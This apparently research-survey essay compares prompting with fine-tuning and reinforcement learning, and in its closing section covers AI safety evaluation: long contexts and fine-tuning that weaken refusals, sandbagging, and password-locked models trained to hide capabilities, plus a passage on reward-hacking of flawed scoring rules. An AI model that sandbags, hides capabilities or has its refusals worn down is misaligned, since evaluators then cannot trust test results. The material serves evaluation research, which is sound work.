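These are the best scores at any prompt length. After the one-time training, prompting was within 1.4 points of task-specific fine-tuning on all four tests. The low starting score on the bank messages may make the improvement look larger than it is. Bertsch and colleagues got 87% from an earlier version of the same model by prompting alone, when they allowed only valid labels as output.

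The model also seems to have learned to use long lists of examples, whatever the task. When He and colleagues left all the classification datasets out of training, the trained model was worse than the original at classification with fewer than 200 examples in the prompt but much better with more.

The result depends on how closely the examples in the training prompts resemble the input. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), models trained with random examples gained little when a closely related example was available, while models trained with similar examples did worse on inputs that had no close match. Training with a mix of both gave good accuracy in both situations.

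This method changes the weights once, so it isn't strictly an alternative to fine-tuning. But it shows that a pretrained model's accuracy with a long prompt depends on how the model was trained, not only on its architecture and the examples. The original Mistral had the same context window and could fit the same examples, but it needed further training to use them well.

### Frontier models

Larger models might make prompting more competitive. Ghosh and colleagues expect fine-tuning to improve with size too and to keep its lead. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because fine-tuning had already reached an AUC above 0.99 on the invented language and had almost no room to improve, while prompting still had room.

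The available comparisons with frontier models don't settle this, because the fine-tuned model is small and the prompted one is large. In *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026), models had to predict an action from the contents of a screen. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.783 on a measure of similarity in meaning, against 0.482 for GPT-5.5 and 0.459 for Claude Opus 4.7. Neither frontier model was given examples, which may partly explain their low scores, since examples would have shown what kind of answer was required. The choice of model to fine-tune mattered even more, since another model trained on the same data scored only 0.44.

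Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 with and without examples in the prompt. Without any, it found the floor that deforms most in about half of the hard building frames. With 32 solved examples, it did about as well as a simple physics formula that takes 30 lines of code. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 30 percentage points higher, but had trained on about 4,000 frames. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra examples and didn't try a many-shot prompt. Training on thousands of examples can therefore make a small model more accurate than a much stronger one with a few dozen in its prompt, but the result doesn't establish how the two would compare if both had 4,000.

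The form of the answers also mattered. When Li and colleagues trained on the same descriptions but gave the model only a pass or fail verdict for each frame, it didn't learn to find the weak floor. When they gave it a ranking of all the floors, its accuracy on taller frames rose from 25% to 86%. The result of a comparison between prompting and fine-tuning could therefore depend on the labels, even when the inputs are the same.

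To compare prompting and fine-tuning on the same frontier model, researchers would have to fine-tune that model, which its developer may not allow. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list includes fine-tuning for only two GPT-4.1 models, both marked as deprecated, and only for existing users. A new customer using OpenAI's tools can therefore adapt GPT-6.2 Astra only through the context.

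### The cost of each answer

Fine-tuning costs money up front, while a long prompt adds to the cost of every answer. Providers can reduce the second cost by caching, which means storing the keys and values the model computed for the prompt and reusing them for later queries. Caching works only if every query starts with the same text, which gives a fixed prompt another advantage over one tailored to each input. According to *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), caching requires a prompt of at least 1,024 tokens with OpenAI and Anthropic and 4,096 with Google, and the savings grow in proportion to the prompt's length.

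In the bank message example, the full training set has about 270,000 tokens. We assume that a new message takes 20 tokens and its label takes seven. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, or $0.40 if cached, and $40 per million output tokens. Storing a prompt for 30 minutes costs $10 per million tokens. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 costs $25 per million tokens for training, $3 for input and $12 for output.

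| Method | Cost up front | Cost per message | Cost of 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, full training set in the prompt, no cache | None | $2.16 | $216,000 |
| Astra, full training set in the prompt, cached | $2.70 | $0.11 | $10,800 |
| Astra, 750 examples in the prompt, cached | $0.20 | $0.0085 | $850 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1, ten epochs | $67.50 | $0.00014 | $14 |

The last column excludes upfront costs, and the cached prompts would cost somewhat more in practice because the cache expires. The table includes a row for 750 examples because Bertsch and colleagues found that Llama-2 with the 80,000-token window needed only that many to reach 95% of its best accuracy on the bank messages. Astra might need more or fewer. At these prices, fine-tuning becomes cheaper overall than the full cached prompt after about 600 messages, and cheaper than the shorter one after about 8,000.

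The table compares prices for the same workload, but the models aren't equally capable. The difference in cost comes mainly from the length of the prompt. Cached input is cheaper on Astra than on the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, where it costs $0.75 per million tokens.

For developers who run their own models, the difference in speed can be much smaller. He et al. estimate that with caching, a model fine-tuned on one task takes 80% as long per query as their model with a long prompt. They also estimate that their one-time training takes 70 hours and that fine-tuning takes about an hour per new task, so their method saves training time only for more than 70 tasks. Bertsch et al. also point out that keeping many fine-tuned models available can cost more than running one general model with a different prompt for each task.

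## Whether prompts can match skills trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning provides no target answers to copy into a prompt. A developer could put the model's best attempts in the prompt, but *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta et al.) notes that one worked reasoning example can exceed 10,000 tokens. At that length, a million-token window holds at most about a hundred attempts, while a training run can use hundreds of thousands. The developer could instead search for an instruction that raises the score.

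GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer in four is right and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. GRPO scales these differences by their spread, then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. When every answer gets the same reward, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that question, as *P^2O* (2026) explains. The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before training can help. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

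### One success in k attempts

The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score rises from 5% to 45% with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but falls from 99.9% to 50% when it gets 128 attempts per problem and only one has to succeed (k = 128).

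Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark at larger k, typically in the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, accuracy at k = 1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

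Yue and colleagues also measured how well the original 7-billion-weight model predicted the trained version's answers to two competition problems. Its perplexity on them was about as low as on the most predictable of its own answers. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes the model sample good reasoning more often but doesn't create new reasoning. By contrast, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model given supervised training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above the original across the range of k.

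The main objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. The trained models did better on this measure at every k.

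Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the reasoning on the hardest problems by hand. On grade-school mathematics, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six for the original model and four of six for the trained one. These samples are small, and the programming results are better evidence because guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. The original models overtook the trained ones at large k there too.

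None of this sets a limit on what longer or larger training runs can do, and Yue and colleagues leave that question open. A test in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that longer training can help. The task was to find a path between two points in a graph, and the original model's reward was close to zero. Reinforcement learning made almost no progress for about 250 steps, and then the reward began to rise. A slow start is expected when successes are rare. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

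The two sides also disagree partly because they mean different things by "new ability". Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that the test should be whether an output turns up within a practical number of attempts, since every permitted output already has some probability. If a model finds a solution once in a million attempts, a test with k = 1,024 attempts will miss it 99.9% of the time. Training that makes the model find this solution routinely has, for practical purposes, added an ability.

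### What each view implies for prompting

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what the model can already do, prompting has a better chance of matching it, because the prompt only has to make good attempts more likely. But a high pass@k doesn't show that any prompt can do this, because the measure relies on a checker that knows the right answer to pick out the successful attempt. Picking one attempt out of 128 takes up to seven bits of information, and the choice is different for every problem. A fixed prompt can't supply those choices, so it can only help if the good attempts share something that text can convey, such as a habit of checking each step.

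Even after reinforcement learning, models often fail to produce these solutions in a single attempt. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and the trained models' single-attempt accuracy was still more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. They deliberately gave the original models no worked examples, so their experiments don't measure how much a good prompt would have helped.

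If training adds a new skill, the prompt has to explain a procedure that the model rarely or never carries out unprompted. This may still be possible, since models can follow new instructions, but the prompt writer has few successful attempts to work from until the trained model can produce some.

Under either view, matching the trained model's accuracy is easier than reproducing its behavior. On Minerva, reinforcement learning increased the number of problems that the 7-billion-weight Qwen model never solved. A prompt that fully reproduced the trained model's behavior would have to make the original model fail on those problems too.

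### Evolving a prompt

The best-known evidence in favor of prompting comes from GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each step. It works as follows:

1. Run the system on a few training questions and record its reasoning, its outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages from a compiler.
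2. Show this record to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites one of the prompts.
3. Test the new prompt on the same questions. If the score improves, add the prompt to a pool and test it on a validation set.
4. Choose the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one validation question, and repeat.

The fourth step keeps prompts with different strengths as candidates for revision. When Agrawal and colleagues always revised the prompt with the best average score, the search tended to stop improving after an early success.

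The finished prompts contain detailed advice about the task. For a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice, GEPA produced a prompt with instructions to use the second search to find what the first one missed instead of repeating the question. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

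Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each task.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
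| Using an outside model without revealing private details (PUPA) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |

On average, GEPA gained 9.6 points and GRPO gained 3.7. The paper reports that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO, but this figure counts only the attempts GEPA needed to find its best prompt (678 for IFBench). Most of the GRPO runs trained LoRA weights, but a check with full fine-tuning gave a similar result.

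GEPA's rewriting model received explanations of what went wrong, while GRPO received one number per attempt. Wahi therefore separates how quickly a method finds a good behavior from which behaviors it can express. GEPA's results are strong evidence that it finds good behaviors quickly, but they don't establish that prompts can express everything a longer training run would have taught.

### Stronger baselines

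GRPO's gains in that comparison were small, and on IFBench it did worse than no training, so the trained models may have been a weak baseline. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, a later audit of prompt optimizers, Chen (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with unoptimized prompts on the same six benchmarks and got 47.3% on AIME-2025 and 65.0% on LiveBench-Math. Both scores are higher than those Agrawal and colleagues reported after either GRPO or GEPA. The settings may have differed, but the original comparison evidently didn't reach the model's best performance on mathematics.

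Chen also found that GEPA beat unoptimized prompts, raising the average from 51.1% to 62.5%. But GEPA's elaborate search seems less important, because a simpler method matched its average on GPT-4.1-mini with fewer than half as many attempts. In that method, a language model proposes many prompts, each after looking at a few random examples, and the best one is kept. GEPA still did better on several reasoning tasks. Chen didn't compare either method with a trained model on these benchmarks.

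Tiwari and colleagues did, on other tasks and with much longer training. Agrawal is one of the paper's lead authors, which makes it unlikely that they used GEPA badly. They again used Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Original model | GEPA prompt | Reinforcement learning | Both, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a program's output (CodeIO) | 22.8% | 30.2% | 41.4% | 43.7% |
| Check difficult claims (HoVer-hard) | 2.6% | 10.1% | 19.7% | 22.9% |

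The GEPA prompts achieved about two-fifths of the gain from reinforcement learning on each task. The CodeIO comparison was made after 1,100 reinforcement learning steps of 256 attempts each, about 280,000 in total, which is nearly 12 times as many as GRPO had in the original study. Prompt search seems to work better than reinforcement learning when attempts are scarce, but to fall behind when training can continue for long enough.

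Training also taught the model much of what the prompt provided. When Tiwari and colleagues optimized a prompt first and kept it fixed during reinforcement learning, the final scores were 41.5% and 19.3%, almost the same as without the optimized prompt. But optimizing a prompt after training still helped. In a separate evaluation on HoVer-hard, GEPA raised the trained model's accuracy from 16.4% to 19.3%.

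Prompts helped most early in training on the graph task. When GEPA revised the prompts during training, reward began to rise at around step 50 instead of step 250. The model rewriting the prompts could use information about where a proposed path went wrong, even when every attempt failed and reinforcement learning had no successful attempts to compare with the failures. On competition mathematics, however, nearly all the gain came from updating the weights. The model used for that task had been specially prepared and was poor at following instructions, which put prompting at a disadvantage.

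Other studies also found tasks where prompt search fell short. In *Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026), a simple optimizer rivaled GEPA, but GRPO did better on some interactive games. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to search for an instruction that would make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions in the same cases as human respondents did. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had found no instruction better than the original.

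*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) suggests that some of these failures are due to the optimizer rather than to prompting itself. Biddulph and colleagues used three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring rules, such as one that rewarded flattering trusting users and correcting skeptical ones. In two of the three, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. When they gave GEPA sample answers from the trained model, it found better prompts that it had previously missed, which narrowed the gap. The gap didn't close completely, and they suspect that some strategies are hard to put into words.

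### A prefix trained to reason

ReasonCACHE, a method from Gupta and colleagues, replaces the written prompt with prefix-tuning. The prefix can start as the keys and values of a few worked examples, which is the same as ordinary in-context learning until training begins. Gradient descent then adjusts those vectors to make the solutions in a large training set more likely. The trained prefix can draw on far more examples than would fit in the context, but it takes up at most 1,024 positions.

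They trained a Llama 2 model on short math solutions and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The prefix scored 44.8 points higher than the best prompt made of worked examples and needed 90% less computation per answer. It needed 59% less training data than LoRA to reach 50% accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test where the prefix had beaten both LoRA and full fine-tuning, its answers were 34% shorter than those of the fully fine-tuned model.

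Gupta and colleagues construct a small example to explain the advantage of prefixes over LoRA. Suppose all the input vectors in an attention layer are multiples of a single vector, positive for one class and negative for the other, and the layer should output (1, 0) for the first class and (0, 1) for the second. If LoRA changes the value matrix, the new matrix still maps every input to a multiple of one vector, so all the outputs lie on one line through the origin. No such line contains both targets. A prefix can store both targets as values and use its keys to direct each class to the right one.

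The example depends on an input with very little variety. Gupta and colleagues note that a written chain of thought adds more independent vectors, which loosens the restriction on weight changes. In an answer thousands of tokens long, full fine-tuning can probably add as many new directions as the prefix can. So the argument may explain why a long prefix beat low-rank LoRA, but not why it beat full fine-tuning on GPQA-Diamond. Overfitting is another possible explanation, since Gupta and colleagues found that both kinds of weight training overfit when data was limited.

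ReasonCACHE also doesn't settle whether a prefix can match reinforcement learning, because all the trained methods in its main comparison learned from written solutions. On competition mathematics, the prefix didn't improve accuracy, and the methods that changed weights lowered it to about 10%. Gupta and colleagues suspect that their training solutions, which they limited to 4,096 tokens, were too short to teach the long reasoning these problems require.

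Even if trained prefixes fully matched reinforcement learning, the result would apply only to them, because a hard prompt may be unable to produce the same keys and values. In these experiments, soft prompts and prompts made of worked examples both brought only modest gains.

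## How generalization differs between context and weights

Most of the comparisons so far used test questions of the same kind as the examples. A developer may also want answers that follow from the examples but look different from them. When Ghosh and colleagues slightly changed the grammar of their invented language, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well. On other tests of this kind, one method succeeds almost completely and the other fails, even though both use the same text.

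### Facts in reverse

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the sentence "B's mother is A", with invented names for A and B. The model can then say who B's mother is but may not be able to say who A's child is. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse. If the sentence is in the model's context instead, the model can usually answer both questions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reversed question has to use the inverse relation ("child" for "mother"), because swapping the names alone may produce a false statement.

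The training objective partly explains why the fine-tuned model fails to answer the reversed question. Fine-tuning on "B's mother is A" raises the probability of A after "B's mother is". It doesn't directly raise the probability of B after "A's child is", which the model needs to answer the reversed question. When the sentence is in context, the attention layers can use either name to find it and copy the other name.

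In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using invented facts that the model couldn't have learned in pretraining. One dataset, from Berglund and colleagues, describes fictional celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the training sentences always put the name before the description. For a second group, some sentences put the name first and others put the description first. The test gave the model a description from the first group and compared its probability for the right name with its probabilities for three wrong ones.

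With the whole dataset in its context, Gemini chose the right name almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, it almost never did, although guessing would have scored 25%. On every question, the fine-tuned model preferred names that had followed a description in training. Its near-zero score therefore reflects this learned preference as well as missing knowledge.

### Chains of facts

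Context also did better than fine-tuning on comparisons between nonsense words, but by a smaller margin. The model read that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Nonsense words may make a long context harder to use. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy in context fell considerably.

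They also tested syllogisms. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model did better than chance, perhaps because it associated troff with yomp through glon. Such associations lead to wrong answers for most other forms of syllogism, such as when "some" replaces "all". The model did much better with the statements in context.

The largest dataset imitates ordinary knowledge, in which facts support each other. It describes a hierarchy of 110 animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with nonsense words for all nouns, verbs and adjectives. Translated back into English, the tests looked like this:

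| Test | What the model read | What it had to infer | Advantage of context over plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | A fact in one wording | The same fact in another wording, in the same order | Some |
| Reversal | Dogs are a type of mammal | Mammals include dogs | Larger |
| Syllogism | Dogs are mammals, and mammals are warm-blooded | Dogs are warm-blooded | Larger |
| Held-out category | Only which larger category something belongs to | Everything else that follows | Minimal |

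Here plain fine-tuning did better than chance even on reversals. A model that has read "birds include eagles" has probably also read that eagles have wings, which makes it easier to guess that eagles are a type of bird. The held-out categories remained hard for both methods, so a model won't necessarily draw every conclusion from text in its context.

Lampinen and colleagues didn't always give the two methods the same amount of text. On the largest datasets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in context, partly because the documents repeat many facts and partly because the researchers saw interference as the context grew. In-context learning therefore did better with less text, but a developer can't assume that it would still do better with all the documents in context. The advantage also depended on the model, since in-context learning with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did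 worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers tested an invented procedure for rewriting formulas, which turns bˣ into xᵇ, for example. Putting examples in context generally worked better than fine-tuning when there were few of them, but adding more hardly helped, while fine-tuning kept improving. Bertsch and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with full fine-tuning overtaking long prompts on most of their classification datasets.

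### Adding inferences to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues found that in-context learning could also improve the data for fine-tuning. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also put the whole training set in the model's context, repeated one of its documents at the end, and asked the model to infer everything it could from that document and the others. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original data and the new text.

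This augmented fine-tuning did about as well as context on the celebrity reversals, and better on the nonsense comparisons and many of the hierarchy tests. It worked best when the researchers split the documents into sentences and trained on each separately. They suggest that if a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the second changes the weights very little.

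There are weights that let the model answer the reversed questions, and gradient descent finds them when the training data contains the right sentences. At least part of the gap between context and fine-tuning must therefore come from the training data and procedure, not from what weights can represent. But augmentation also makes the test easier, because the added text may contain the statement being tested.

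Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, checked for this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fine-tuned the model on two separate hierarchies of invented facts but augmented the data for only one. The extra text improved reversals that the model couldn't work out from other facts on the augmented hierarchy, but didn't measurably improve them on the other. The model had learned the added facts but hadn't learned to reverse facts in general.

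Training the model to reason generalized better. Chaudhry and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach it to write out relevant facts from memory before answering. On syllogisms about the first hierarchy, this worked about as well as having all the documents in context. The model also improved on the second hierarchy, which they had left out of the reinforcement learning.

Reversals remained difficult when there was no other route to the answer. On the celebrity questions, the plainly fine-tuned model failed even with 16 attempts. The reasoning model sometimes succeeded by going through the names it remembered. When asked for a free-diver who had swum with the Kraken, it recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer and an astronaut, among others, and rejected each one. Every step used a fact in the direction the model had learned it, from name to description. The model often made mistakes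 in these checks, and it remained much less accurate than a model with the facts in context.

### Information the model has but doesn't use

The search through names works only if the weights already contain enough information to answer the reversed question. Chlon and Huang offer a way to measure the difference between having information and using it. For data that the model receives through its context or its weights, they prove that on average

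gain = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

all in bits. The gain is the increase in log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Prior repair is what the model gains by correcting its general expectations, such as which answers are common. Decoding loss is the amount by which its prediction falls short of the best one that the stored information allows.

Chaudhry and colleagues' version of the celebrity dataset has 120 names. Suppose each name is equally likely to be the answer, and a model starts by giving each the same probability. Identifying the right name then takes log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits, and a model that has memorized the name-to-description facts has stored all 6.9 bits. If it still gives every name the same probability after training, its gain is zero and its decoding loss is 6.9 bits.

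*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, by Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), proves that this can happen in a simplified one-layer transformer. Attention in this model only averages the vectors for a name and a relation, so a single matrix W, the product of two trained matrices, holds all the facts. Gradient descent here tends toward the W that fits the data with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

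A small example with one married couple shows the effect. Let the columns of W stand for the person in the question and the rows for the answer, with Alice first and Bob second. To store "Alice's husband is Bob", the bottom-left entry has to be large, say 1. The matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that satisfies this is

[ 0  0 ; 1  0 ]

The top-right entry would lead from Bob to Alice, but it stays at zero because any other value would increase the norm. Now add sentences that contain no information about the marriage, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Suppose they require both diagonal entries to be 1 as well. There are now two natural candidates:

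[ 1  0 ; 1  1 ], with nuclear norm √5 ≈ 2.24

[ 1  1 ; 1  1 ], with nuclear norm 2

The second has the smaller norm, so training favors it, and it includes the link from Bob to Alice that no sentence stated. This example leaves out how the relation in the question then determines whether the answer is Alice or Bob. Ma and colleagues prove a general version for two or more couples. They assume that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", which amounts to assuming that pretraining has already taught the model that the two relations are inverses.

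They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 invented couples. With only the forward facts, accuracy on the reversed questions stayed near zero, but it reached about 50% after they added sentences of this kind. The method is fragile because it depends heavily on the wording and on the length of the names. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" helped, but "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long. Even so, the result is better evidence than augmentation that the data and procedure cause much of the failure, because the added sentences never stated a reversed fact.

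Changing the training task can also help. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a Gemma 3 model with four billion weights to predict each complete fact from a copy with some words blanked out. Accuracy on celebrity reversals rose from near zero to 45%, but fell to zero when the blanks never covered the name the reversed question would ask for. The model seems to need practice at predicting that name from the rest of the fact.

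Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations for facts and their reversals. The activations for a fact and its reversal were far apart. Given the change in activations from one fact to another, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether the second was the reversal of the first or an unrelated fact. The model therefore seems to store the two directions separately, although this test could have missed a more complicated connection between them.

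### Why context can be more flexible

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) propose a general explanation in *Latent learning*. Training changes the weights to help with the current task, and it may leave out information in the text that would help only with a different task. When the text is in context, the model can process it again for the new task.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 20,000 facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them. The models learned the forward facts and could reverse a fact that was in their context. But when they had to rely on their weights, their accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was close to zero, even though they had trained on the other 99% of the reversals.

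The same thing happened with ciphers. Each cipher had a table that gave a code for every symbol. For some ciphers, the training data included the full table but no messages encoded with certain entries. The models could recite these tables, and they could encode messages correctly when the table was in context. Without the table in context, they failed on the entries that no training message had used.

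When the researchers trained and tested models with relevant training documents in context, mixed with irrelevant ones, the models could do both reversals and ciphers. This depended on some of the original training documents containing both a fact and its reversal, or both a table and a message, which gave the models practice at using one part of a text to predict another. Without such documents, accuracy was about 12% on reversals and 6% on ciphers. So the flexibility of in-context learning depends partly on training the weights first.

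In a maze task, models had to find objects they had often passed in training but never had as goals. Recalled episodes helped, but the models still did far worse than on familiar goals. Context may therefore help less when the new task requires a long sequence of actions than when it requires a single fact.

### Patterns that no example states

An older argument for context is that it helps models notice shortcuts. In *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, Yin, He and colleagues (2024) gave models arithmetic problems in which some terms could be ignored because they were multiplied by an expression that always equaled zero. Three other tasks hid similar shortcuts in computer code, logical formulas and descriptions of relationships. The researchers tested seven models, each with up to about seven billion weights, using either up to 32 examples in context or 1,600 training examples.

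On the three tasks other than arithmetic, examples in context did better than fine-tuning for all seven models. On arithmetic, fine-tuning did better for four of them. Qwen1.5-1.8B, for example, scored 89.9% after fine-tuning and 63.4% with examples in context. But fine-tuning lost this advantage on arithmetic problems unlike the examples, where the model scored 32.1% after fine-tuning and 34.5% in context.

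Part of in-context learning's lead on the other tasks may come from fine-tuning for only one epoch. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy on the logical formulas from 71.9% to 41.7%, which looks more like the result of a badly tuned training run than a limit of fine-tuning.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which fine-tuning generalized further than learning from context. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance between an unnamed "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. No statement identified the city, but the model could then say that it was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without reasoning step by step. In other tasks, models inferred the bias of a coin from single flips, or the formula of a function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

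GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks when it had such documents in its context instead. On the city task, it did no better than the baseline. The comparison favored fine-tuning, which used about 5,000 statements per city, while the context held at most 200 documents. The shortage of documents may not be the main reason for the worse results, because increasing their number from 10 to 200 made little or no difference. But Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks to demonstrate what fine-tuning can do, and they didn't allow the model to reason about the documents in its context. A current reasoning model could probably locate the city from a few distances.

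Fine-tuning on these tasks may work by linking the new label to something the model already represents, such as Paris. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests similar tasks on different checkpoints from a pretraining run. After fine-tuning on the same data, some checkpoints generalized well and others poorly. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely. The effect of fine-tuning on a dataset therefore depends on the pretrained model, as the effect of prompting does.

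Some datasets change a model's general character whether they are used for fine-tuning or placed in context. Following an earlier fine-tuning study, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*) put harmless biographical facts about Hitler in the context of Llama 3.3 70B, phrased as the model's own answers. After about ten of these, the model identified itself as Hitler and answered unrelated questions differently. But three other datasets from the earlier study, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had almost no such effect in context, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a context can bring out a character only if pretraining has already given the model a coherent picture of it.

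### What a failed prompt rules out

If the prompted model gives the right celebrity's name with probability 0.95 and the fine-tuned model does so with probability 0.05, their output distributions on that question are at least 0.9 apart in total variation. That gap is larger than any small ε, so the two methods aren't equivalent when they use the same data. On the city task, the fine-tuned model does better, at least for direct answers from GPT-3.5.

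However, the definition of reach allows any prompt, and these experiments tried only a few. The prompt "City 50337 is Paris" would probably be enough for a model to answer the questions about the city, but a developer must already know which city it is to write that prompt. GPT-3.5 worked that out from the distances during fine-tuning. Even the same text can have different effects depending on how a prompt presents it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* when they gave models identical answers either as demonstrations to continue or as documents to consult.

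To match the fine-tuned model on the celebrity questions, a prompt would have to make the model describe Daphne Barrington when asked about her but fail to name her when given the description. A list of facts alone would let the model name her too, so the prompt would also need something like an instruction not to identify people from descriptions. Lampinen and colleagues had no reason to try this because they were looking for correct answers.

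If fine-tuning on one training set fails to produce a behavior, that also doesn't show that fine-tuning can't produce it. Fine-tuning on augmented data produced reversals that fine-tuning on the original data did not.

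## Overriding safety training and recovering hidden capabilities

When one prompt fails to produce a behavior, another prompt or a fine-tuning run may still succeed. This is a serious problem in safety tests, because testers are looking for unwanted behavior. For example, a developer may check before release whether a model can help someone attack a computer network. The model's weights stay the same after the test, but its behavior can change, because users supply contexts that the testers never tried. A long context can weaken a model's refusals. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues note in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) that fine-tuning can remove them.

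A model may also do badly on a test without refusing anything, which is called sandbagging if it is deliberate. One successful attempt proves that a model has a dangerous capability. To rule the capability out, testers would need to know that no prompt elicits it, and for some models that no fine-tuning does either. They can try only a few of each, so failed attempts don't prove that the capability is missing.

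### Capabilities behind a password

Nobody has a list of what a real model can do, so it is hard to measure how often testers miss a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid capabilities themselves, by fine-tuning models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password was an ordinary sentence placed before and after the question. Most of the training prompts for the weak answers contained a wrong password, so the model learned to respond only to the right one. A tester without the password sees only the weak answers, and the researchers can use the password to measure what the tester missed.

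Password-locked models are built so that some prompt brings out the hidden capability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if it performs the task well when given a reasonable prompt, which can't supply the capability itself. An instruction to imitate a professional translator would count, but a prompt that includes a French-English dictionary would not. The capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works, so these models show that such a prompt can exist and still be hard to find.

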